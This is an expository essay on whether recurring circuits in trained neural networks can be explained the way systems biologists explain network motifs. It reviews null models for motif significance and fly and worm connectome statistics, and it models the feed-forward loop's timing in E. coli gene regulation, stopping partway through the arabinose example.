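# Network motifs, canonical neural computations and the explanation of learned circuits

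## What it would mean to explain learned circuits by recurring patterns

A network motif is a small wiring pattern that occurs significantly more often in a network than in comparable randomized networks. Systems biologists have found motifs in the networks through which genes regulate one another, and they explain each motif by what it does for the cell. Neuroscientists have a related idea, the canonical computation, which is an operation they think the brain applies to different inputs in many areas. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study how artificial neural networks compute their outputs. They describe circuits, which are parts of a trained network whose components together carry out an identifiable computation, and some of these circuits recur. It is an open question whether recurring circuits can be explained in the way biologists explain motifs.

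Researchers have described many circuits in language models. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists circuits that compare two numbers, work out who receives an object in a sentence, or pick up a pattern from the prompt. It is less clear what these descriptions show collectively. According to the review *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), each case still has to be interpreted individually. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) asks which other models are likely to have a circuit found in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and what would justify saying so. The field has no agreed principles for answering this. Trott borrows two terms from psychology, idiographic for research that characterizes an individual case and nomothetic for research that looks for generalizations. Circuit research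 mostly aims for generalizations while studying particular models.

### Theories of the middle range

Sociology once had a similar gap between small empirical studies and a few all-embracing systems. In *On Sociological Theories of the Middle Range*, Robert Merton (1949) proposed working between the two. A middle-range theory covers a limited class of cases, so it is more general than a description of one case but narrower than a theory of the whole field. (The essay carries the date of a 1949 book, but its wording comes from the 1968 edition.)

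One of Merton's examples applies the theory of relative deprivation to families after a disaster. The theory holds that people judge their own situation against that of others they regard as comparable. It therefore predicts that a family with heavy losses may feel less deprived than one with lighter losses, if the people around it lost even more. Common sense suggests instead that the more a family has lost, the more deprived it will feel. Studies of disasters supported the theory. They found that the feeling of being better off than others rose with actual loss up to the category of highest loss, and only then declined. The theory applies wherever people compare themselves with a reference group, and in each new setting it yields predictions that could turn out false.

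Merton also distinguishes a theory from an empirical generalization, which is an isolated statement that certain things go together. "Most language models contain circuit C" would be such a generalization. A theory of C would start from assumptions about the task, the data and the training process, and derive from them where C should appear and preferably also where it should not. Merton also wanted special theories to be gradually consolidated into more general ones, because he thought a field with only special theories risks ending up with hypotheses that contradict one another.

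### Networks, transformers and circuits

An artificial neural network is a series of simple arithmetic steps with adjustable numbers. Suppose a network must take two positive numbers, x and y, and output the gap between them, so that 5 and 2 give 3, and so do 2 and 5. Each of its units multiplies x and y by two numbers, called weights, and adds the results. It passes on the sum if the sum is positive and zero otherwise. The network's output is a weighted sum of what the units pass on. The network needs only two units for this task. One has the weights 1 and −1, so it passes on x − y when x is larger. The other has the weights −1 and 1, so it passes on y − x when y is larger. The output adds the two.

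Nobody sets such weights by hand. They start at random values and training adjusts them. The loss is a number that measures how far the outputs lie from the right answers over a set of examples. Gradient descent works out, for every weight at once, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

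Here θ(t) is the set of all weights after t steps, L is the loss, ∇L is its slope with respect to each weight, and η is the step size. The random starting weights depend on the training seed, a number that initializes the random number generator. Two networks with the same design and data but different seeds start from different weights and may end up with different ones.

Most current language models use a design called the transformer. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, for each token position. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) gives the usual picture of this running vector, the residual stream, as a channel that all components share. The token's own vector goes in first. After that each component reads from the stream, computes something and adds its result back. Some of these components are attention heads, which move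 information between positions: a head scores the available tokens for relevance to the current one, turns the scores into proportions that sum to one, and brings over a correspondingly weighted average of information. The others are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), small networks much like the one above, which transform the vector at each position separately. Since every component adds, the stream after layer ℓ is a plain sum. Barez and colleagues write it in essence as

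h(ℓ) = h(0) + Σ [Attn(k) + MLP(k)], for k = 1 to ℓ,

where h(0) is the token's initial vector and the other terms are the outputs of each layer's heads and MLP. This is convenient for anyone who wants to take a model apart, because it gives each component a separate contribution to examine.

A single unit often stands for more than one thing. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports a unit in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers therefore prefer to speak of features rather than units. A feature is a pattern of activity, often a direction in the space of possible activity vectors, that correlates with a concept and causally affects how the network handles it.

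In graph theory, a graph is a set of nodes joined by edges. An edge is directed if it runs from one node to another, as when one gene regulates a second. A node's degree is the number of edges it has, which can be split into incoming and outgoing edges. A circuit is a small part of the network's graph, with features or components as nodes and the flow of information as edges. In InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues traced how units that detect curves receive input from simpler curve detectors in the layer before. The positive weights between them follow the shape of the curve, and simpler detectors tuned to the opposite orientation inhibit the later unit.

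In that image model, the edges join neighbouring layers. In a transformer, the residual stream lets any component influence any later one, so the graph of possible connections is dense and does little to show which ones matter. Researchers have to decide which edges to keep before they can identify a pattern. This problem hardly arises with a biologist's list of which gene regulates which.

### Two senses of "recurring"

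A pattern can recur many times within one network, as motifs do, or occur once in each of many networks. Universality, the hypothesis that networks trained separately on similar data form similar features and circuits, concerns the second kind of recurrence. Neither kind implies the other. A wiring pattern might occur hundreds of times in one model and never in the next, and a circuit that occurs exactly once in every model would not stand out in a count made within a single model.

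Olah and colleagues distinguished motifs from universality and gave early examples of both. They took the term "circuit motif" from systems biology. One of their motifs, "unioning over cases", appears in how InceptionV1 detects dog heads. The network processes left-facing and right-facing heads in two separate pathways that inhibit each other, and later units respond to either orientation. These are motifs in a looser sense than the biologists', because the researchers identified them by inspection and did not test whether they occur more often than in randomized networks. As evidence for universality, they pointed to curve detectors in four image models of different design, but acknowledged that this evidence was anecdotal.

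Universality also raises the question of what makes two circuits the same. Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak version, in which models converge on the same algorithm but may encode it differently, from a strong version, in which the internal representations converge as well. They find the weak version better supported. Trott proposes five respects in which circuits might correspond: what they do, where in the model they sit, when in training they form, how they connect to other components, and which region of weight space they occupy. Two circuits can correspond in some of these respects but not others, so a claim that "the same circuit" recurs is incomplete unless it specifies which. For example, when Trott compared small language models across seeds, heads that attend to the previous token formed at about the same point in training but not reliably in the same layer.

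### Four claims that an explanation needs

Suppose a pattern does recur. To explain it in the way biologists explain motifs, by what it is good for, takes four claims:

- **Recurrence.** The pattern occurs more often than some stated baseline would lead one to expect, within a network or across networks.
- **Function.** The pattern does a stated job in the network that contains it, and the job suffers if someone removes or alters the pattern.
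- **Optimality.** Under stated constraints, the pattern does this job better than the available alternatives, or is the only thing that does it.
- **Attainability.** The process that built the network, whether evolution or gradient descent, reliably reaches the pattern from its usual starting points.

Establishing one of these does not establish the next. In the network that computes the gap between two numbers, for example, a pattern can recur without having any function. If the network has eight units and each weight is equally likely to start positive or negative, one unit in four will, on average, start with two negative weights. Because x and y are positive, such a unit is silent, meaning that it always outputs zero. A small change in its weights makes no difference to the loss, so gradient descent never moves them. The chance that a network starts with at least one silent unit is 1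 − (3/4)⁸, or about 90 percent. A comparison of a hundred seeds would therefore find silent units in around ninety of the networks, perhaps more, and deleting all of these units would not change any output.

Now suppose that one of these networks settles on four working units. Two have input weights 1 and −1, two have −1 and 1, and each has an output weight of one half. Removing any one of the four makes the network get half of the possible inputs wrong, so every unit has a function. But two units would be enough, so the four-unit design is not optimal if using fewer units is better. If the number of units doesn't matter, the two designs are equally good. A claim of optimality therefore has no definite meaning until someone specifies the criterion for comparing designs.

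Finally, if the network has only two units, the opposed pair is the only exact solution, apart from rescaling the units or swapping them. At least one unit starts out silent with probability 1 − (3/4)², or 7/16, and the other cannot do the job alone, so gradient descent misses the only correct design for at least that fraction of seeds (about 44 percent). Even a sound proof that this design is the best possible would therefore be a poor guide to what a given network contains. Conversely, a pattern can be common without being useful, since training produces silent units nine times out of ten and they contribute nothing.

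### Who hopes for what

Olah and colleagues thought that motifs might eventually matter more than individual circuits. They could imagine a "periodic table of visual features" if universality held in its strongest form. If it mostly failed, they thought researchers would have to focus on a few important models and hope that these stopped changing every year.

Some researchers would accept that second outcome. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) describes a recent split in interpretability between an ambitious camp, which wants a full explanatory theory, and a pragmatic camp, which mostly wants interventions for particular cases. Someone who needs to change one behaviour of one model may not care whether the circuit exists anywhere else. Automated tools that find the circuits in each new model might further weaken the demand for theory. Trott replies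 that such tools would produce a vast number of descriptions, and that people would still need a theory to say how models are alike.

Simon and colleagues expect a mathematical theory of the training process, which would be broader than a theory of circuits. They call it learning mechanics and compare it to physics, with mechanistic interpretability as the biology of deep learning. Interpretability has so far concentrated on which mechanisms trained networks contain. A theory of training could help explain how and why those mechanisms form, and interpretability would provide definite phenomena for the theory to explain. Of the four claims, the theory would help most with the one about attainability. It would help less with the one about function, since they concede that it would be too low-level to settle questions of meaning on its own. They also find universality encouraging, because behaviour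 that many different systems share should depend on what those systems have in common, and so should have a simpler description than any one of them. That seems right if the similarity is real, but they acknowledge that the apparent convergence of representations depends heavily on how one measures similarity.

Much of the optimism that there is something simple to find comes from biology. John Wentworth's *Book Review* (2019) of Uri Alon's textbook *An Introduction to Systems Biology* opens with a biologist who used a genetic algorithm to evolve an electronic circuit and asked an engineer what it did. The engineer refused to analyse it because nobody had designed it for humans to understand. Wentworth once expected organisms and deep neural networks to be similarly opaque, and Alon's book was a major reason for giving up that view. Alon holds that evolution "converges again and again onto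 a defined set of circuit elements". In the gene network of the bacterium *E. coli*, one three-gene pattern occurs 42 times, where a random network would have about two. Wentworth adds an argument from robustness. Cells must work despite constant random disturbance, only a few designs can do so for several of their tasks, and people can understand those designs.

Readers of the review objected that the examples are a biased sample. Textbooks cover mechanisms that researchers already understand, so the book is weak evidence about the rest. Another reader made the same point about a single organism. A map of a gene network shows only the links that biologists have detected, and loops and tangled connections are harder to detect, so the map looks simpler than the cell. Wentworth answered that a system nobody has understood yet isn't necessarily opaque. On this view, the book is a reason to think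 that any given system is unlikely to be opaque, but failed attempts to understand a particular system remain the main evidence about that system.

This is a good objection to the catalogue of examples, which cannot show what share of biology is comprehensible. It is weaker against one case in the *Book Review*, in which a research group searched by brute force through biologically plausible models for ones that robustly lay out an embryo's body plan. Only models from a few small parts of the range worked, and they all used a similar mechanism. Nobody picked the successful models for their clarity, although people did pick the problem and the family of models. Interpretability research is at least as exposed as biology to this kind of selection. Circuits are usually published only after somebody has made sense of them, so they are a poor sample for estimating how much of a network can be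 understood this way.

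## How to test whether a wiring pattern is more common than chance

The feed-forward loop, in which one gene, X, regulates another, Z, both directly and through a third gene, Y, occurs 42 times in the *E. coli* network. Whether that is more than expected by chance depends on the null model, a set of randomized networks defined by what the randomization keeps fixed. Many later studies follow a procedure from Alon's group. *Network Motifs* (Milo and colleagues, 2002) applied it to networks of genes, neurons, predators and prey, logic gates and web pages.

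### The procedure

1. List the possible patterns. There are 13 ways to connect three nodes with directed edges, and 199 ways to connect four.
2. Count how often each pattern occurs in the real network.
3. Randomize the network by swapping edges. Pick two edges at random, say A → B and C → D, and replace them with A → D and C → B. Skip the swap if either new edge already exists. Continue until the network is well mixed.
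4. While swapping, hold the counts of smaller patterns fixed.
5. Make 1,000 randomized networks in this way and count the pattern in each.
6. Compute the Z-score, which is the observed count minus the mean count in the randomized networks, divided by their standard deviation:

Z = (N_real − N_rand) / SD

A swap changes which nodes are connected but keeps each node's number of incoming and outgoing edges the same. Suppose X → Y, Y → Z and X → Z form a feed-forward loop, and P → Q is an edge elsewhere in the network. Swapping the targets of X → Z and P → Q gives X → Q and P → Z. This breaks the loop, but X still has two outgoing edges and Z still has two incoming ones. Keeping these numbers fixed matters because a gene that regulates fifty others will be part of many triangles by chance.

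Step 4 stops a pattern from scoring highly only because it contains a smaller pattern that is itself common. For three-node patterns, the thing to control is the mutual edge, where two nodes each connect to the other. Milo and colleagues swapped mutual edges only with other mutual edges, and rejected any swap of single edges that would create a new one. For four-node patterns, they required each randomized network to contain all 13 three-node patterns exactly as often as the real one. They measured the mismatch as

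E = Σ |V_real − V_rand| / (V_real + V_rand),

where V is the count of one three-node pattern and the sum runs over all 13. They then kept swapping. They accepted every swap that lowered E and, with decreasing probability, some that raised it, until E reached zero.

A pattern had to meet three conditions to count as a motif. Fewer than 1 percent of randomized networks were allowed to contain it as often as the real network did. It had to occur at least four times with completely separate sets of nodes. Its count also had to exceed the random average by more than 10 percent, which excludes patterns that are only slightly more common than chance, even if the difference is statistically clear.

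The *E. coli* network in this study has 424 nodes and 519 edges. It contains 40 feed-forward loops, compared with 7 ± 3 in the randomized networks, so Z is about 33/3, or 11. The paper gives 10, and the difference comes from rounding in its table. The network of the worm *C. elegans*, with 252 neurons and 509 connections, contains 125 feed-forward loops, compared with 90 ± 10 in the randomized networks. Z is therefore about 3.5, while the paper gives 3.7.

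These numbers depend heavily on what the null model keeps fixed. The simplest null model, the Erdős–Rényi model, keeps only the number of nodes and the average number of edges, and places the edges at random. It predicts about (edges/nodes)³ feed-forward loops, which is 1.8 for *E. coli*, in line with the "about two" in the account of Alon's textbook, and 8.2 for the worm. Fixing each node's degrees and mutual edges raises the expected numbers to 7 for *E. coli* and 90 for the worm. So the worm has fifteen times as many loops as the simplest model predicts, but only 39 percent more than the stricter one predicts. Most of the apparent excess comes from how many connections each neuron has.

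The feed-forward loop was also a motif in yeast and in one class of logic chips, but was rarer than expected by chance in food webs. Randomly adding, removing or rearranging 20 percent of the edges did not change the set of motifs in any of the networks. The paper acknowledges that the method would miss a pattern that matters for function but is not unusually frequent.

### Comparing networks of different sizes

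Z-scores tend to grow with the size of the network. Three of the electronic circuits in the 2002 study are digital fractional multipliers with 122, 252 and 512 nodes. They contain 10, 20 and 40 three-node feedback loops (X → Y → Z → X), while their randomized versions contain about one each. The Z-scores are 9, 18 and 38. The largest circuit has about four times the Z-score of the smallest but about the same number of loops per node, so its higher score is not evidence that it relies more on feedback.

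Milo, Itzkovitz and colleagues (2004), in *Superfamilies of Evolved and Designed Networks*, therefore compared networks by their significance profile. This is the list of Z-scores for all patterns of a given size, rescaled so that the squares add up to one:

SP_i = Z_i / √(Σ Z_j²)

The three multipliers show the effect, even when we compare only the three motifs they share. Their Z-scores are (9, 3.8, 5), (18, 10, 11) and (38, 20, 25). After rescaling, they become (0.82, 0.35, 0.46), (0.77, 0.43, 0.47) and (0.76, 0.40, 0.50), which are nearly the same.

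The 2004 study used this measure to sort networks into a few "superfamilies". One contained the gene networks of microorganisms, and another contained neuronal wiring, protein signalling and the gene networks that guide development. The *E. coli* gene network and the worm's neuronal wiring therefore belong to different superfamilies, although the feed-forward loop is a motif in both. The rescaling also discards the overall size of the Z-scores. A network with Z-scores of 0.3 and −0.4, which are indistinguishable from noise, has the same profile as one with 30 and −40, so a profile is informative only if at least some of the original scores were large.

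### A random grid with the same motifs

Neighbouring neurons in *C. elegans* connect more often than distant ones. Edge swapping ignores distance, so it connects a head neuron to a tail neuron as readily as it connects two neighbours. Artzy-Randrup and colleagues (2004) argued in *Comment on "Network Motifs"* that the worm's motifs may therefore result from how close neurons are to each other.

To show this, they placed 900 nodes on a 30 by 30 grid and connected them at random, with a probability that fell with distance along a bell curve. Nothing in this rule favours any small pattern. They then compared the resulting network with 2,000 randomized versions of itself. Three patterns were significantly over-represented, with Z-scores above 2: the feed-forward loop, the bi-fan (two nodes that both connect to the same two targets) and the bi-parallel (one node that reaches another by two separate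 two-step routes). The 2002 study had reported the same three motifs for the worm.

If Y is near X and Z is near Y, then Z is also fairly near X, so a third edge often closes the triangle. Swapping replaces short edges with long ones, which removes most of the triangles. The grid reproduced the worm's profile of three-node patterns reasonably well, although it was not meant as a realistic model of the worm. It shows that nearness can produce these motifs, but not that nearness produces as many of them as the worm has.

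A second example is preferential attachment, in which each new node tends to connect to nodes that are already well connected. It is one proposed reason why a few hubs have most of the connections in many networks. Artzy-Randrup and colleagues grew networks by two versions of this rule. When every edge ran from the older node to the newer one, feed-forward loops were significantly more common than in the randomized networks. When each edge had a random direction, the loops were significantly rarer. No selection had acted on these networks, so a difference from randomized networks is not enough to show that evolution favoured the loop or acted against it.

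They also concluded that a null model that ignores distance may suit gene networks but be wrong for neurons. If researchers compare both kinds of network with the same null model, their significance profiles may look alike only because the model suits neither.

### The geometric reply

Itzkovitz and Alon, who had both worked on the 2002 study, then worked out which patterns nearness produces. *Subgraphs and network motifs in geometric networks* analyses networks whose nodes sit on a regular lattice and connect with a probability that declines with distance. Part of the result supports the objection. In such a network the number of triangles grows in proportion to the number of nodes, while in the randomized versions it stays constant. Triangles, like every other pattern with at least as many edges as nodes, therefore become over-represented once the network is large enough. The 2002 paper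 had suggested that this kind of proportional growth might be a common property of evolved or designed systems, but it also occurs in these random lattice networks.

But if nearness alone determined the wiring, the direction of each edge would be random. Three edges that form a triangle can be directed in eight equally likely ways. Two of these are feedback loops, one clockwise and one anticlockwise, and six are feed-forward loops. The expected ratio of feedback to feed-forward loops is therefore 1:3, however steeply connections decline with distance and whatever the dimension of the lattice. For the worm's strong connections, those with at least five synapses, Itzkovitz and Alon report a ratio of 0:40. If each of 40 triangles had an independent one-in-four chance of being a feedback loop, the chance of finding none would be (3/4)⁴⁰, or about one in 100,000. This figure is rough because real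 triangles share edges, but nearness alone clearly does not account for the worm's wiring.

A lattice model might account for the worm's low ratio of feedback to feed-forward loops if it includes a direction of flow. The worm's sensory neurons lie mostly in the head, and signals run from them towards motor neurons. If all edges in a lattice run the same way, feedback loops are impossible and the ratio is 0:1. A partial bias could also be enough. The full set of synapses, weak ones included, has one feedback loop for every 22 feed-forward loops, and the formula for a one-dimensional lattice gives that ratio when about 95 percent of edges run in one direction.

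Itzkovitz and Alon give two arguments against this combined explanation. First, a strong bias would make mutual connections rare, since one of the two edges must run against the preferred direction, but mutual connections are fairly common in the full network. Second, among the strong connections, they compared two four-node patterns whose nodes have the same degrees. The fully biased lattice produces the two in a ratio of 0.8:1, but in the worm the ratio is 0.08:1. They conclude that geometry is not the only source of the motifs and that functional constraints probably also contribute.

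The first half of that conclusion is well supported, but the second half goes further than the evidence, because the mismatches count against two simple models without favouring any particular alternative. A note in the paper also limits the 1:3 prediction to lattices that do not reproduce the real network's degrees. Degrees matter because a feed-forward loop contains a node with two outgoing edges and a feedback loop does not, so a few neurons with many outputs would shift the ratio towards feed-forward loops. The reply concerns distance, so it does not change the result about preferential attachment.

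### Choosing among random networks

This dispute had a precedent in ecology. In 1975 Jared Diamond argued from the distribution of birds on the islands of the Bismarck Archipelago that some species keep others out. Connor and Simberloff replied in 1979 that one should first compare the pattern with random distributions that keep the actual number of islands each species occupies and the actual number of species on each island. *Network motifs and their origins* (Stone, Simberloff and Artzy-Randrup, 2019) shows that ecologists had developed nearly the whole motif procedure by 1992. The ecologists counted "checkerboards", where each of two islands has a species that the other lacks. They then randomized the table of which species live on which islands, using swaps that preserve its row and column totals, and computed a Z-score. Ecologists have argued about the right null model for more than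 forty years.

Statisticians use the term "configuration model" for choosing a network at random from all those with given degrees. Fosdick, Larremore and colleagues (2017), in *Configuring Random Graph Models with Fixed Degree Sequences*, point out that this description fits eight different models. The models differ in whether a node may connect to itself, whether two nodes may share several edges, and whether the ends of edges are treated as distinguishable.

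The third choice can change the answer. Suppose a network has four nodes with degrees 2, 2, 1 and 1 and undirected edges, with self-connections and repeated edges allowed. There are six such networks, and two of them are connected. If we label the ends of the edges and count every way of joining them in pairs, there are 15 pairings, and eight of them give a connected network. The probability that a random network with these degrees is connected is therefore 1/3 if all networks are equally likely, or 8/15 if all pairings are. These differ because each of the two connected networks corresponds to four pairings, and each of the others to only one or two.

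Fosdick and colleagues show that the labelling makes no difference for networks without self-connections or repeated edges, because each such network corresponds to the same number of pairings. Motif counts usually use networks of this kind. The labelling matters when a researcher includes genes that regulate themselves or treats each synapse between two neurons as a separate edge.

Whether the null model fixes the degrees has a larger effect. *Stability from Structure* tested whether dynamically stable patterns are over-represented in a metabolic network. Replacing an Erdős–Rényi null model with edge swapping, which preserves degrees, almost reversed the results, so that patterns that had been over-represented became under-represented. Konagurthu and Lesk (2008), in *On the origin of distribution patterns of motifs in biological networks*, examined several large biological networks and found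 the common patterns about as often in corresponding random networks. They doubted that a pattern's frequency is reasonable evidence of selection.

### The fruit fly's brain under four null models

A connectome is a complete wiring diagram of a nervous system or brain. In *Network statistics of the whole-brain connectome of Drosophila*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2024) analysed the first connectome of an adult fly's brain, which has 127,978 neurons and 2.6 million connections of at least five synapses each. They compared it with four null models, two of which include spatial information. In the table, reciprocity is the probability that if one neuron connects to another, the second also connects back (0.138 in the fly). Clustering is the probability that two neurons with a common partner also connect to each other (0.046).

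| Null model | What it keeps fixed | Reciprocity, fly relative to null | Clustering, fly relative to null |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős–Rényi | Average number of connections | 858 times | 144 times |
| Configuration | Each neuron's in- and out-degree | 43.8 times | 7.6 times |
| Distance | Connection probability within and beyond 50 micrometres | 45.9 times | 10.9 times |
| Brain region | Degrees, and connection rates within and between 78 regions | 7.2 times | 2.9 times |

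Both measures stay above chance throughout, so nearness of the kind these models include does not fully explain them. But the excess shrinks by a factor of 50 or more between the first row and the last. Compared with the configuration model, the brain also has a "rich club" of about 40,000 well-connected neurons that connect to one another more than their degrees would predict. This rich club disappears when the brain is compared with the brain-region model, so the pattern of connections between regions is enough to account for it.

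For three-node patterns, Lin and colleagues used only the two models without spatial information. In the whole brain, feed-forward loops and three-neuron feedback loops are both over-represented. The three patterns with just two one-way edges are under-represented, even though they are by far the most numerous, at 86 to 130 million occurrences each. When the same test is applied separately to the connections within each region, feed-forward loops remain over-represented in most regions, though not in several that serve navigation and memory. Feedback loops are under-represented in most regions. A likely reason for the difference is that randomizing the whole brain scatters connections across regions and so destroys triangles of every kind, which makes any locally wired network look rich in them by comparison. Whether feedback loops are over-represented therefore depends on where one draws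 the boundary of the network.

For connections between whole brain regions, *The exponential distance rule based network model predicts topology* (Péntek and Ercsey-Ravasz, 2024) proposes a null model with one parameter, in which the number of axons falls exponentially with axon length. The model reproduces many properties of the fly's regional network, but not the marked difference in strength between the two directions of a mutual connection. Péntek and Ercsey-Ravasz regard that difference as a better candidate for a functional explanation.

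### Connectome studies of 2026

A connectome normally records which neurons connect, but not whether one excites or inhibits the other. Szilagyi, Gulyas and colleagues (2026), in *Signed motif analysis of the Caenorhabditis elegans neuronal network*, added predicted signs to the worm's 3,638 chemical connections. Labelling each connection as excitatory, inhibitory or unknown gives 710 three-node patterns to count. Their null models keep the wiring fixed and randomize only the signs, so a high Z-score means that signs and wiring are not independent. It does not measure whether the wiring pattern itself is unusually common.

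Two ways of randomizing the signs gave different results. Shuffling neurotransmitters among the neurons, then working out the new signs from the receptors on the receiving cells, gave 38 over-represented and 9 under-represented patterns. Shuffling the signs directly among the connections gave 147 and 148. Part of the gap probably comes from the denominator of the Z-score, which is the standard deviation of a pattern's count across the randomized networks. Giving a neuron a new transmitter can change many of its outgoing signs at once, so counts vary more than when each connection changes separately. The first method is the more informative comparison because it also respects what each cell's receptors allow.

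Feed-forward loops with three excitatory connections were over-represented in the main analysis. The researchers also tested how much their results depended on unknown or wrongly predicted signs. These loops were the only notable pattern that did not remain over-represented in those tests, while 75 to 80 percent of the other over-represented patterns did.

Other recent work uses increasingly strict null models to locate the source of a property. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) models activity in the brain of the fly larva and compares it with three kinds of random network. The loosest matches the connectome in size and density, another matches degrees and connection weights, and the strictest preserves the architecture of cell classes. If the strictest model reproduces a property, cell classes are enough to explain it. If not, the explanation must lie in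 how individual neurons connect within those classes. *Pre-registered spectral and certified mixing analysis* (2026) applies similar reasoning to the male fly's central nervous system, down to individual cell types. Shuffling connections within pairs of cell types reproduced one feature, a group of 11 to 13 neurons that traps a random walk, in two of three randomized networks. Three networks are too few to say how often that would happen; the larval study used 1,000 for its degree-and-weight comparison.

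The same problem affects artificial networks that borrow their wiring from biology. In *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026), networks built on the fly's motion-detecting circuit at first appeared to have an advantage over randomly wired ones. The result changed substantially once the researchers replaced the naive random wiring with degree-preserving random wiring and removed a difference in initialization between the networks.

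### What a high Z-score licenses

The Z-score of 10 for feed-forward loops in *E. coli* means that a network drawn at random from all those with the same degrees and mutual edges would almost never have 40 loops, as the real one does. Few biologists would have expected the real network to be a typical draw from that set, and rejecting this one null model does not favour any particular alternative. Selection for what the loop does could explain the excess, but so could spatial nearness, a common direction of flow or growth around hubs, each of which can raise the count of feed-forward loops even without selection for small patterns.

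A stricter null model can rule out some of these candidates, but only those that someone has built into it. It can also remove too much. If evolution favoured an arrangement of cell types because of the loops it creates, a null model that preserves cell types will also contain those loops, and their Z-score will be close to zero even though selection favoured them. A low score therefore doesn't prove that a pattern is useless, and a high score shows only that the pattern is more common than in the stated baseline. To find out whether the feed-forward loop does anything for the cell, researchers have to take measurements on the loop itself.

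## What the feed-forward loop does in a cell

A gene is a stretch of DNA from which the cell makes a protein. Proteins called transcription factors bind to the promoter, the DNA at the start of another gene, and change how fast the cell makes that gene's protein. Activators raise the rate and repressors lower it. In a gene network, X → Y means that the protein of gene X is a transcription factor for gene Y. Many transcription factors work only when a small signal molecule binds to them. The signal can switch such a protein on or off almost at once, while the cell needs many minutes to build up a new protein. The timing of the feed-forward loop depends on this difference in speed.

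### Eight types and two gates

Each of the loop's three arrows can activate or repress, which gives 2³ = 8 types. Mangan and Alon analysed all eight in 2003. Four are coherent, meaning that the direct path from X to Z has the same overall effect as the path through Y. The other four are incoherent, meaning that the two paths have opposite effects.

Two types make up most of the feed-forward loops in both *E. coli* and yeast, according to *The Incoherent Feed-forward Loop Accelerates the Response-time of the gal System* (Mangan, Itzkovitz and colleagues, 2006). In both types, X activates Y and Z. Y also activates Z in the coherent type 1 loop, but represses it in the incoherent type 1 loop.

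The signs do not determine how Z's promoter combines its two inputs. If X and Y both activate Z, the cell may make Z only when both are active (an AND gate) or when either one is (an OR gate). With two possible gates for each of the eight types, there are 16 versions of the loop. The motif counts based on unsigned wiring do not distinguish among them.

### Why the coherent loop delays its response

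Take a coherent type 1 loop with an AND gate, and suppose that Z needs at least an amount K of Y. While X is active,

dY/dt = b − aY,

where b is the rate at which the cell makes Y and a is the rate at which it loses Y, through breakdown and through dilution as the cell grows. Without active X, production stops and dY/dt = −aY. The equation for Z has the same form, with its own rates b′ and a′:

dZ/dt = b′ − a′Z, if X is active and Y is above K,

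dZ/dt = −a′Z, otherwise.

If X stays active, Y levels off where production equals loss, at Y_st = b/a. Starting from zero, it gets there along the curve

Y(t) = Y_st (1 − e^(−at)).

Production of Z begins when Y reaches K. Setting Y(T) = K and solving for T gives the delay:

T = (1/a) ln[1 / (1 − K/Y_st)]

Suppose Y has a half-life of 30 minutes. Then a = ln 2/30 per minute, and 1/a is about 43 minutes. If K is half of Y's steady level, the delay is 43 × ln 2, or 30 minutes. If K is a fifth of the steady level, it is 43 × ln 1.25, or about 10 minutes. If K is higher than the steady level, Z never turns on.

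When the signal ends, production of Z stops without this delay, because X becomes inactive at once and the AND gate needs both X and Y, however much Y is left. The Z already in the cell then declines at its usual rate. Biologists call this a sign-sensitive delay because the circuit delays its response when the signal starts but not when it ends.

The delay filters out brief signals. With the threshold K at half of Y's steady level, a 20-minute signal brings Y to only 37 percent of the steady level, so the cell makes no Z. The filter can fail when signals come close together. If a second 20-minute signal starts 10 minutes after the first ends, Y is still at 29 percent and reaches K 15 minutes later, so the cell makes Z for the last five minutes of the signal.

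A sharp threshold simplifies the calculation but is not needed to produce a delay. The textbook chapter *Analysis of feedforward loops* models production of Z as rising gradually with Y and still finds a delay, though a shorter one.

With an OR gate, the delay moves to the other step. Active X is enough to start production of Z, so there is no delay at ON. When X becomes inactive, Y keeps production going until it has fallen from Y_st to K, which takes (1/a) ln(Y_st/K). This version bridges short gaps in a signal. The threshold also has the opposite effect on the length of the delay, as these values for a half-life of 30 minutes show:

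| K as a share of Y's steady level | AND gate: delay at ON | OR gate: delay at OFF |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 minutes | 70 minutes |
| 0.5 | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 0.9 | 100 minutes | 5 minutes |

### How the incoherent loop speeds up a response

In the incoherent type 1 loop, active X starts production of Z immediately. Y builds up meanwhile, and once it passes its threshold it represses Z. Suppose this repression cuts the production rate by a factor F. Before Y takes effect, Z rises towards F times its eventual steady level, so it passes half of the steady level after

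t = (1/a′) ln[2F / (2F − 1)],

provided Y has not reached its threshold by then. A gene that X regulates without the loop corresponds to F = 1, and takes one half-life. For a half-life of 30 minutes and F = 5, the time falls from 30 minutes to under 5. If Y needs 30 minutes to reach its threshold, Z will by then have risen to two and a half times its steady level, and it falls back afterwards. When repression is nearly complete, the steady level is close to zero and the whole response is a pulse.

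A simply regulated gene that ends at the same level of Z as the loop needs a weaker promoter to avoid making too much, so it starts slowly. The loop can start with a strong promoter and still end at a low level. Mangan and colleagues note that a gene whose protein represses its own production gets a similar speed-up without the loop.

### Tests in living bacteria

These predictions are for three genes in isolation, but a real loop has many other connections. Alon's group tested them in *E. coli*, using genes for digesting sugars. When glucose runs short, the cell makes cyclic AMP (cAMP), a signal molecule that activates the transcription factor CRP. CRP is X in the systems for arabinose and galactose, two other sugars.

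In the arabinose system, CRP increases production of the transcription factor AraC, and the two together activate *araBAD*, a set of genes for breaking down arabinose. This is a coherent type 1 loop with an AND gate. *Structurally robust biological networks* explains that AraC activates these genes only when arabinose is bound to it. The cell makes a significant amount of AraC even without CRP, so Y (AraC) does not start from zero, and the delay should be shorter than the formula predicts.

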